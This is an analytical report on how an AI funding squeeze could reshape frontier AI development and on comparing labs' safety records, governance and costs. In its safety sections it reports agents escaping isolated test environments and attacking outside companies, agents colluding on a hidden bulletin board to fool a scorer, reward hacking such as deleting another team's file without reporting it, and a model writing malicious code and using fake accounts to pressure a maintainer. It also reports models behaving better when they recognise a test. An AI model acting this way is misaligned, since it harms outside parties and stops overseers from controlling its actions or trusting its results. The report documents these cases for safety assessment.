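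Measuring by chip ownership gives a very different result. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs. If both closed, an index based on ownership would hardly change, even though two leading frontier developers would be gone.

A lease can concentrate frontier development as much as a merger. If xAI had rented all its chips to Anthropic at the end of 2025, the index of concentration in computing power would have risen by 390 points, to 2,609. The American authorities presume that a merger is likely to increase market power if it adds more than 100 points in a highly concentrated market. But merger rules wouldn't normally apply to a lease.

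The index also gives little weight to small developers. A developer with 2% of the computing power adds only 4 points, but it could still release a dangerous model or refuse to join an agreement. So a simple count of the companies able to train frontier models is often more useful for assessing safety.

### Whether newcomers could afford to enter

A single training run costs much less than you might expect from the labs' total spending. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). He attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms. A commenter replying to backslashN pointed out that the largest models may have needed more (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

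An H100 chip can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low numerical precision that Epoch AI uses for its comparisons. If it runs at a third of that speed and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost:

10²⁶ ÷ (6.6 × 10¹⁴ per second) = 1.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or 42 million chip-hours

42 million × $2 = $84 million

About 20,000 chips could do this in three months. Many companies could raise $84 million even in a squeeze.

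But Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models in half a year, enough for more than 100 such runs. Much of such spending goes to experiments to find out which methods work. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other research, not to final training runs. A newcomer that already knew the best methods could skip many of these experiments, but the leading labs keep their methods secret.

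Researchers who leave a lab take some of its knowledge with them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, both senior figures at OpenAI, later left to start Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab respectively. A squeeze would make more researchers available, because falling share prices would reduce their pay and failing labs would lay people off. But the two newer startups both raised billions of dollars before they had a product to sell, and investors would be much less willing to fund such companies in a squeeze.

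A new company can start more cheaply with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It can train the model further without paying for the first and often largest stage of training. But it would begin some months behind the frontier, need its own research to catch up, and depend on someone else continuing to release good models. Free models can also make entry less attractive by pushing down the prices a newcomer could charge.

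Better algorithms don't necessarily favor newcomers either. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects that AI's growing role in algorithm research could speed up progress even without much larger training runs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The labs with the best models and the most chips would probably benefit first. Vipra and Korinek had suggested that if models learned to improve themselves, only incumbents that invested even more would gain lasting advantages.

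New companies that could copy last year's frontier model therefore seem likely to enter the market. Reaching this year's frontier would be much harder, unless the leading labs slowed down too.

### What happened after the dot-com bust

People who argue that a bust helps newcomers usually cite the collapse of internet and telecom shares after March 2000. Telecom companies had laid far more fiber-optic cable than anyone needed, and many had borrowed to do it. Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, and WorldCom followed in July with what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. The online retailers Pets.com and Webvan, a grocer, also closed. Amazon survived, helped by about $670 million it had raised from bond investors weeks before the crash.

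Other companies bought the failed networks cheaply. A company owned by Singapore's state investment fund paid $250 million for 61.5% of Global Crossing. Cogent, a young internet provider, bought PSINet's American network for about $10 million and used it to undercut older competitors. Larger companies later took over much of the rest. Verizon bought WorldCom's successor in 2006, and the network operator Level 3 bought Global Crossing in 2011.

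Cheap bandwidth also made new services possible. YouTube started in 2005 and Netflix began streaming films in 2007, and neither had to build a national fiber network. AI newcomers could likewise rent infrastructure that someone else had paid for.

But YouTube raised only about $11.5 million from investors before Google bought it in 2006. Computing alone for a research program like Anthropic's costs about $19 billion a year, and would still cost almost $5 billion if chip rents fell by three quarters. The telecom precedent therefore suggests that a bust would help companies that build products on AI models much more than it would help new frontier developers.

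Chips also lose their value faster than fiber. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. YouTube appeared five years after the crash began. At Epoch's rate, a new chip would do about 3.7 times as much work per dollar as one bought five years earlier. So a newcomer would have to use cheap chips soon after the bust, when raising money would be hardest. The buildings and power connections would stay useful for longer.

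A squeeze might not make chips cheap. Strong demand had raised the price of renting one by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May. If lenders became cautious but customers kept buying AI services, other companies, probably Google, Microsoft or Anthropic, would quickly rent the failed companies' data centers. Chips would be much more likely to become cheap if customers stopped buying, but a newcomer would then struggle to earn revenue.

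### Chinese developers

An American funding squeeze would only partly affect Chinese developers. Alibaba can fund its models from its online shopping and cloud computing businesses, much as Google uses advertising profits. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, while Moonshot AI and Z.ai have relied more on outside investors and are more exposed. National and local governments also support the industry through investment funds and cheaper electricity or computing. The state could increase this support if American labs faltered, though it could also decide that the country had too many similar companies.

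Chinese developers' main shortage is chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the American ban on advanced chips and had never been money. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, and the share had been falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That was equivalent to roughly a million H100s, while OpenAI alone was using 1.74 million. If American companies failed and had to sell their advanced chips, export controls would also stop Chinese companies from buying most of them.

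Chinese developers stay close to the frontier despite having less computing power, so indexes based on computing power understate their importance. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (Epoch AI, 2026) counts the leading Chinese labs as globally competitive in capability, although Epoch AI's estimates of use so far cover only American developers. Algorithmic progress particularly helps Chinese developers because it lets them train a strong model with fewer chips.

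A squeeze could therefore reduce the number of American frontier developers without changing the world total. Suppose five American labs are at the frontier and two Chinese labs are eight months behind. If two of the American labs stop and the other three slow down because they have less money, the Chinese labs may catch up. The world would still have five frontier developers, but they would be in two countries instead of one.

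### Three possible line-ups

Which American developers remained would depend mostly on how long the squeeze lasted and whether customers kept buying.

| Line-up | American frontier developers | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broad | Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI | The squeeze lasts about a year, or OpenAI freezes its costs or sells shares at a lower price. SpaceX keeps enough chips to train Grok. |
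| Narrow | Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft | New money stays scarce for 18 months or more, and OpenAI can't control its costs. Microsoft takes over its models or hires its researchers. SpaceX rents out most of its chips. |
| Hyperscalers only | Google, Meta and Microsoft | Demand for AI disappoints for several years, so Anthropic can't pay for the computing power it has ordered. Profits from advertising and software hold up. |

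The broad line-up is the most likely outcome of a short squeeze, since none of the five would have to leave. Microsoft could become the sixth if its own models reached the frontier. The narrow line-up has only one fewer developer, but it replaces two companies that now make their own decisions with one much larger company. It would also require competition authorities to accept Microsoft's deal. If they didn't, and OpenAI stopped frontier work, only three American developers might be left.

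The least likely outcome is that only the hyperscalers remain, because Anthropic's reserve would last for years even if its revenue stopped growing. Amazon might also rescue or buy Anthropic before the money ran out. Among the hyperscalers, Meta is the least certain to remain, because it reached the frontier so recently and a long slump could turn its shareholders against further spending.

Any of these groups could include Chinese developers. They would have the best chance of catching up in a long slump, when even the richest American companies might train new models less often.

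## How the likely survivors compare on safety

In the narrow line-up, Microsoft takes OpenAI's place at the frontier and SpaceX rents out most of xAI's chips. Whether that would make AI development safer depends on how safety-minded each of these companies is, meaning how willing it is to give up money, speed or market share to reduce the risk of serious harm from its models. A funding squeeze removes companies that run short of money or lose interest in frontier models, so it would favor safety-minded companies only if they were also better funded or more committed to building those models.

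Outsiders have to infer this willingness from what a company has promised, what it has done, how its models behave in tests, and who has the power to stop a release. Promises are the easiest to compare, but companies can withdraw them. A company's actions are better evidence, but outsiders can't see most of them. Tests produce exact numbers, but they measure models rather than companies. Who can stop a release matters most when stopping it would cost the company many billions of dollars, and no company is known to have faced that situation yet.

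### The AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the latest edition, published in July, the institute's staff collected evidence about nine companies up to June 3 and sorted it into 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best. A B is worth 3.0, a C 2.0 and a D 1.0. Each domain score is the average of the experts' grades, and the overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

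| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) |

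The gap between Google DeepMind and Meta is almost twice the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. In risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities, the top three companies got the same letter grade, with OpenAI slightly ahead. None of them did well on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Since the previous edition, OpenAI and xAI have fallen and Meta has risen.

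The panel relied mainly on what companies chose to publish, so a careful but secretive company would get poor grades. The institute also couldn't verify the companies' claims. Some indicators measure cooperation with the institute more than safety. Companies get credit on one for answering the institute's survey, which xAI didn't do this time, and on another for endorsing a 2025 statement the institute organized against building superintelligence.

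Both of these indicators belong to the information-sharing domain, and leaving that domain out doesn't change the order. Converting the remaining letter grades back into numbers gives averages of about 2.4 for Anthropic, 2.0 for OpenAI, 1.8 for Google DeepMind, 1.0 for Meta and 0.3 for xAI. This is only a partial check, because grades in the other five domains also depend heavily on public documents.

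The Index doesn't grade Microsoft or Amazon because it concentrates on companies with the most capable models, so their absence doesn't show how careful they are. Leaving them out still creates a large gap in the evidence, since Microsoft appears in two of the three line-ups.

### What the companies have promised

Most of these companies have a safety framework, a document that says which dangerous capabilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has one. For example, if a company finds that its new model could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, the framework might require it to add filters, restrict access and protect the model weights from theft before release. OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with its newest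 models, reports on all of these.

A framework requires a sacrifice if it obliges the company to stop when its safeguards aren't good enough, even if competitors carry on. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges of this kind, according to the Future of Life Institute. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The panel asked Anthropic to reverse the change it made in the third version of its framework. xAI's framework has a more basic problem, because it has no procedure linking a breached threshold to the decision to release a model.

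Microsoft and Amazon published their own frameworks in early 2025. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal described in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The draft puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires a model to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

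These are strict requirements, but Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft code in training. It plans to revise the code and use it to guide development from 2027. Anthropic already trains its models on a comparable document. Microsoft's code mostly constrains its models' behavior, so it offers little evidence about whether Microsoft would delay a profitable model that its staff considered unsafe.

### What they have done

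Anthropic has the clearest record of giving up business. It refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. It also withheld its Mythos model from general release because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. Both decisions cost Anthropic potential revenue, though they may have helped its reputation. The Index panel still criticized the company for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many civilians.

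OpenAI and Anthropic have both failed to contain their own AI agents. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to stay isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents also broke into outside companies from a supposedly secure environment.

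OpenAI later disclosed six new safety incidents and said it was introducing a process for staff to report safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By mid-October it had published 19 cases, according to Fortune. It is hard to rank companies by these counts, because a company that looks for incidents and publishes them will seem worse than one that doesn't. A shorter public list at xAI or Meta could mean fewer incidents or less disclosure.

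#### Letting outsiders in

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own staff's. They have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to remove some confidential information.

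Those removals can be extensive. Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR reported that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, but the public largely has to trust the reasoning behind those conclusions.

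Some critics don't think METR deserves that trust. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR is too small for the job and too close to the people it examines. METR had acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also pointed out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. This last objection is the most serious, because Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, and banks can't remove their supervisors.

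OpenAI announced a similar program in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Anthropic has given employee-like access to fewer organizations, but on broader terms. Its other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

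Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out criteria for an evaluator's independence, such as not owning shares in the company it evaluates. But some of Anthropic's evaluators have commercial interests in AI. One of them, the consulting firm Accenture, also helps businesses adopt AI. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund such work and no standard for what evaluators should see.

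Other developers may soon have to follow. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. If the government enforces the deadline, a company could still replace an auditor it disliked but couldn't easily go without one, which would partly answer Gyges' objection. Enforcement would also bring Google, Meta and xAI closer to Anthropic and OpenAI on outside auditing. The Index panel had already asked Google DeepMind for an independent audit.

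#### The resignations of 2026

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. He said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). Speaking for himself rather than for Anthropic, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but considered current models low-risk. The same month, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, which addresses part of the criticism but doesn't slow its development of new models.

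By early October David Robinson had left OpenAI, calling its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). Robinson had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, which are among the main sources outsiders use to judge the company. His criticism gives some reason to doubt how well those reports reflect OpenAI's practice.

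Coxon and Robinson knew their employers from the inside, so their resignations are a reason to treat Anthropic's and OpenAI's relatively good grades with caution. But the resignations don't show that the two labs are less careful than their competitors. The labs employ many people who worry about catastrophic risk, and such people are more likely to resign over it. Speaking out is also harder at some companies. The Index criticized Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids someone from criticizing the company.

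### How their models behave in tests

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that companies rarely report how their frontier models do on standard tests of responsible AI, so independent results are useful. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of its own results. One of its tests measures reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. One model deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

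Gray Swan ran each model several times through 25 scenarios and averaged how often it cheated. Gray Swan lists the results for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, and Faisal reports the others.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

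The large differences are probably real, but the small ones may be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, also scored 4.1%, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. Fable 5.2 could therefore plausibly be about as honest as Gemini 4 Neon, but Grok 4.7's score is far outside that range.

The test is a poor way to rank companies because models from the same developer can get very different results. One Google model cheated in 8.0% of runs and another in 62.8%. Anthropic's older Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1%, more than three times as often as its successor. These differences could reflect a model's age, its size or a change in training. The ranking also depends on what Gray Swan measures. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent reads.

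Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of its safety committee. This doesn't mean the results are wrong, and Gray Swan publishes its data. But OpenAI's first place would be more convincing if a group without such ties to AI developers had found the same thing.

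Other tests give a mixed picture of OpenAI. Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, in cybersecurity simulations before its release. The model attacked targets outside its assignment more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). The institute had turned off the filters that normally block such attacks, so the tests measured what the model would attempt rather than what it could do to an ordinary target.

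Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did something similar outside a simulation. During a July test by the same institute, with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm, and Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Newer Claude models attacked less often when the institute replayed the scenario, but their output also more often included statements that they were being tested.

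That makes good results harder to interpret, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. OpenAI found more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor. Even careful graders can miss cheating. The AI Security Institute uses another AI model to look for cheating in records of a model's reasoning and actions, and describes its figures as lower bounds.

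The companies' safeguards against misuse also differ in strength. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get a model's help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood its attempts, while the safeguards on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for less than $300. xAI's result is consistent with its low Index grades. Google's is less consistent, since its testing practices earned the same grade as Anthropic's and OpenAI's but Gemini did much worse than their models.

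### Who can stop a release

A company with good policies might still release a dangerous model if the people in charge want to. Anthropic and OpenAI have unusual governance structures meant to prevent this, while the other companies leave release decisions mainly to executives, a founder or an ordinary board.

#### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against other people's interests and a stated public purpose. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust are meant to have no financial stake in the company. The Trust can elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors, according to the company's November filing.

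The seven founders control most other shareholder decisions. Before the listing, Anthropic planned to issue a single special share to a company they own. It carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors, but gives the founders no extra claim on profits. If every other shareholder wanted a director who would release models faster, the founders could outvote them, and the Trust would still choose the board's majority.

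This protects Anthropic from impatient shareholders, but it doesn't guarantee caution. The Trust's main power is over who sits on the board. If the directors approved a model the trustees considered dangerous, the trustees would have to persuade or replace them, perhaps within days. The founders also run the company, so their votes protect their own judgment, good or bad. In 2023 Anthropic said a sufficiently large majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If a similar rule still applies, the founders' votes could help block or pass such a change.

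A rescue could also undo these protections. If Amazon bought Anthropic in a squeeze, Amazon's management would probably decide what to release, unless the deal preserved the Trust's role.

#### OpenAI's foundation

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the company that makes ChatGPT and can remove them. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to halt a release, under commitments OpenAI made to Delaware's attorney general in 2025. On paper, this power is more direct than the Trust's, because the committee doesn't have to replace anyone first.

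The foundation isn't fully separate from the company, however. When the structure took effect in October 2025, almost the same people sat on both boards, and the foundation owned about a quarter of the company. It therefore gains a great deal if OpenAI succeeds commercially. The Index panel also wanted OpenAI to stop its leaders from overruling the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group that reviews risks. The employees' revolt over Sam Altman's firing in 2023 showed that a board can be unable to enforce a decision it has the legal power to make.

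#### Founders, shareholders and the government

Mark Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, so whether the company delays a model depends heavily on him. Elon Musk has similar power at SpaceX through shares with extra votes. Both founders can accept lower profit for the sake of safety, but no one inside their companies can easily make them. Alphabet's founders leave daily decisions to its executives. The Index panel found it unclear whether any group inside Google DeepMind can stop a release without the executives' agreement.

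Microsoft and Amazon have no controlling founder or outside trust, so their boards answer to ordinary shareholders, who could punish executives for an expensive delay or a disastrous release. Microsoft once tried to share control over releases with OpenAI through a joint safety board, but in 2022 it tested an early version of GPT-4 with Bing users in India before the board had approved it. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it.

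The US government can also stop a release, whoever controls the company. In June 2026, within days of Fable 5's launch, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend the model for national security reasons. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request. One of the bills that Hashim and colleagues describe would turn this practice into a formal licensing system. Licensing would make who controls a company less important for public releases, but a company can also cause harm with a model it uses only internally, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

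### What each line-up would mean

A funding squeeze would not clearly favor safer or less safe developers, because financial strength and safety grades are not closely related. Anthropic has the best grade and a large reserve. OpenAI has the second-best grade but the weakest finances of the leading labs. Google, the richest developer with an established frontier model, has the third-best grade. xAI has the worst grade of the American companies, and its owner could earn more from its chips by renting them out.

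Customers could help safer developers survive. A business doesn't want an agent that deletes another team's files, so honest agents may bring in more revenue, which would reward Anthropic and OpenAI for some of their safety work. But customers have less reason to pay for protection against disasters that would mostly harm other people. Investors preferred Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, but its much smaller losses could explain that, so their preference isn't good evidence that they reward caution.

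The Index scores give a rough comparison of the three line-ups:

| Line-up | Companies with grades | Average score | Lowest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broad | Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI | 1.78 | 0.65 (xAI) |
| Narrow, leaving out Microsoft | Google, Anthropic, Meta | 2.00 | 1.32 (Meta) |
| Hyperscalers only, leaving out Microsoft | Google, Meta | 1.67 | 1.32 (Meta) |

Microsoft's score could change how the line-ups rank. The narrow line-up would average less than the broad one if Microsoft scored below about 1.15, slightly worse than Meta's score. The hyperscaler line-up would beat the broad one only if Microsoft scored above about 2.02, roughly Google's score. Microsoft's draft code suggests that the company takes human control seriously, but there is too little evidence of its conduct as a frontier developer to say what it would score.

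Averages also give every developer equal weight. If the greatest danger comes from the least careful company, losing xAI would matter more than losing OpenAI, and the narrow line-up would be a clear improvement as long as Microsoft did better than xAI. SpaceX's leases already have a small effect of this kind, because they move computing power from the American developer with the lowest grade to the one with the highest. If the greatest danger comes from the company with the most capable model, the result depends on who leads. Losing Anthropic would then lower the grades at the frontier the most, but Anthropic is among the companies least likely to run out of money soon.

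In the narrow line-up, where Microsoft absorbs OpenAI, OpenAI's safety record would be a reasonable guide if Microsoft kept its safety staff, testing methods and outside evaluators, but a much weaker one if Microsoft bought only the models and hired a few researchers. Either way, the foundation's committee would probably lose its power to halt releases.

The survivors would look less safe if a long slump let Chinese developers catch up. Z.ai and Alibaba scored 0.88 and 0.87, and DeepSeek scored 0.47, below xAI. The panel said their ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own safety efforts. If regulators in Beijing made strict demands, these developers could be safer than their grades indicate, but outsiders would have little way to tell from their published policies.

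## What a shortage of money does to safety work

A funding squeeze can change which companies stay at the frontier and how those companies behave. The AI Safety Index scores of the three line-ups measure only the first effect. A careful lab could survive a squeeze but become less careful under the pressure.

The harm a squeeze does to the survivors' safety work could easily outweigh any benefit from which developers survive. Leaving out Microsoft, the narrow line-up scores only 0.22 points higher than the broad one on the Index. If a squeeze left the narrow line-up but also lowered each survivor's score by a quarter of a point, that lead would disappear.

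### Why a lab short of money might take more risks

Safety research is easy to postpone because its benefits come late and are hard to measure. It is also a small expense. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) describes how the company divides its computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's estimate that safety work took 6% of its AI research compute in one week. If 6% is typical, safety research used about $290 million of computing power a quarter in the first half of 2026, less than 2% of what Anthropic spent in the third quarter. Stopping this research would barely help the company's finances, but would free chips for training the next model or serving customers.

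Monitoring a lab's own AI agents can cost much more. OpenAI put the extra computing power for its new monitoring at about 20%, according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The total cost depends on how much of OpenAI's work the monitoring covers. If it covered a fifth of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI committed to computing power for 2026, it would cost about $2 billion a year.

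A lab could also skip tests to release a model sooner. Suppose a new model would bring in $1 billion a month, and the safety team wants three more months of testing. A lab with $60 billion in the bank can afford to wait, but one with $6 billion that uses up $3 billion a month would run out of money before the tests ended.

Companies near failure also have less to lose. Suppose releasing a model would earn $500 million but carries a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, for which the lab would be liable. A lab worth $1 trillion would pay for all the damage, so the risk costs it $1 billion on average and the release isn't worthwhile. The shareholders of a lab worth $5 billion can lose at most that $5 billion, so the same risk costs them $50 million on average and they gain from the release.

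A lab with few sources of money has to accept more of its funders' conditions. If only one investor is willing to fund it, that investor can push for an earlier launch without mentioning safety. Military customers could also gain influence, because governments can keep buying when private investors pull back.

### Why it might take fewer

A lab with less money may train its next model more slowly. Whether this leaves more time for safety work depends on what else the lab cuts. Suppose a lab has 100 units of computing power a month for research and uses 6 of them for safety, and its next model needs 940 units of capability research. A funding squeeze then cuts the total to 70 units a month.

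| | Capability research per month | Safety research per month | Months to the next model | Total safety research by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the squeeze | 94 | 6 | 10.0 | 60 |
| Safety research protected | 64 | 6 | 14.7 | 88 |
| Both cut by 30% | 65.8 | 4.2 | 14.3 | 60 |
| Safety research halved | 67 | 3 | 14.0 | 42 |

If the lab cuts capabilities and safety research equally, it releases the next model more than four months later but has done no more safety research by then than it would have without the cuts. Regulators and outside researchers still get the extra months. If the lab halves its safety research, it builds the next model more slowly and understands that model less well.

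*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a related choice mathematically. A lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, and a regulator decides whether extra computing power for safety research should come from capability research or from customers. Taking it from capability research delays new capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time but also exposes the world for longer to the risks at each level of capability. Taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. In the model, taking computing power from customers, mostly early on, lowers a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed to 51%, and a 25% chance to 14%.

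The starting probabilities are assumptions, so the results show how the trade-off works rather than how dangerous AI is. They also suggest that a lab in a funding squeeze would be reluctant to take computing power from its customers, because that is when it would most need the money they bring in.

A shortage of money could also help safety work if it led labs to release fewer models. A safety team that tests four models a year instead of eight has twice as long for each. But a lab that needs revenue might instead release many small updates, which cost less to develop than a new frontier model.

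A shortage of money can also make a reputation for safety more valuable, because a lab that lost a large business customer might be unable to replace the revenue with investors' money. This gives the lab reason to prevent failures its customers would notice, but much less reason to study dangers that may appear only in future models.

### Evidence from airlines and workplaces

Economists have studied how money affects safety in older industries, where accidents are common enough to count. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) examined 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. It compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue) in the previous year, allowing for the number and length of its flights, its experience and other conditions.

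In Rose's study of airlines, an operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents (3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42). The margin of error just included zero, but the estimate was larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with itself over time. That makes it less likely that good management explains both the higher profits and the safer flights.

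The effect of profit margins on accidents appeared strongest among smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect for the largest. Among small carriers, each extra percentage point of margin was also associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents (hazards that didn't end in an accident). Large carriers reported more incidents when they were more profitable. As with AI companies' incident counts, the increase may reflect more honest reporting rather than more danger.

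However, a later study by Madsen of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that they were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to Brigham Young University. For every 10% by which an airline's performance differed from its profit goal, in either direction, an accident was 7% less likely. Managers who are close to a target may be the most tempted to save a little on safety. If AI labs behave similarly, the riskiest time may be shortly before a stock market listing, when a lab is trying to meet a revenue forecast, rather than when it is close to collapse.

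Phillips and Sertsios (2013), in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, found that service quality also fell at airlines in financial distress, but that bankruptcy had a different effect. They measured quality by mishandled baggage and late arrivals, and allowed for the possibility that poor service had caused the financial trouble. Since bankruptcy holds off most creditors, an AI lab might also be under more pressure in the months before bankruptcy than during it. Mishandled baggage is only a rough guide to safety, though, because an airline can spend less on baggage handling without spending less on engine maintenance.

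The broadest evidence comes from *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016), which matched injury records from 25,380 American workplaces with the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them, for 2002 to 2009. When a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by one standard deviation (about 22 percentage points), injuries were 5.6% higher the following year. More injuries didn't predict higher debt later, which makes it less likely that accidents had caused the borrowing, but Cohn and Wardlaw warned that the link between debt and later injuries isn't strong evidence of cause and effect.

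To get closer to a cause, they looked at three events that changed some companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. The percentages give the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow:

- In 2004, Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a much lower tax rate. More cash reduced injuries by 8.7%.
- In 2007 and 2008, credit dried up just as some companies had to replace large debts. Less cash increased injuries by 11.9%.
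- Oil prices rose and fell sharply. When oil companies earned more, injuries at their other businesses fell by 8.4%.

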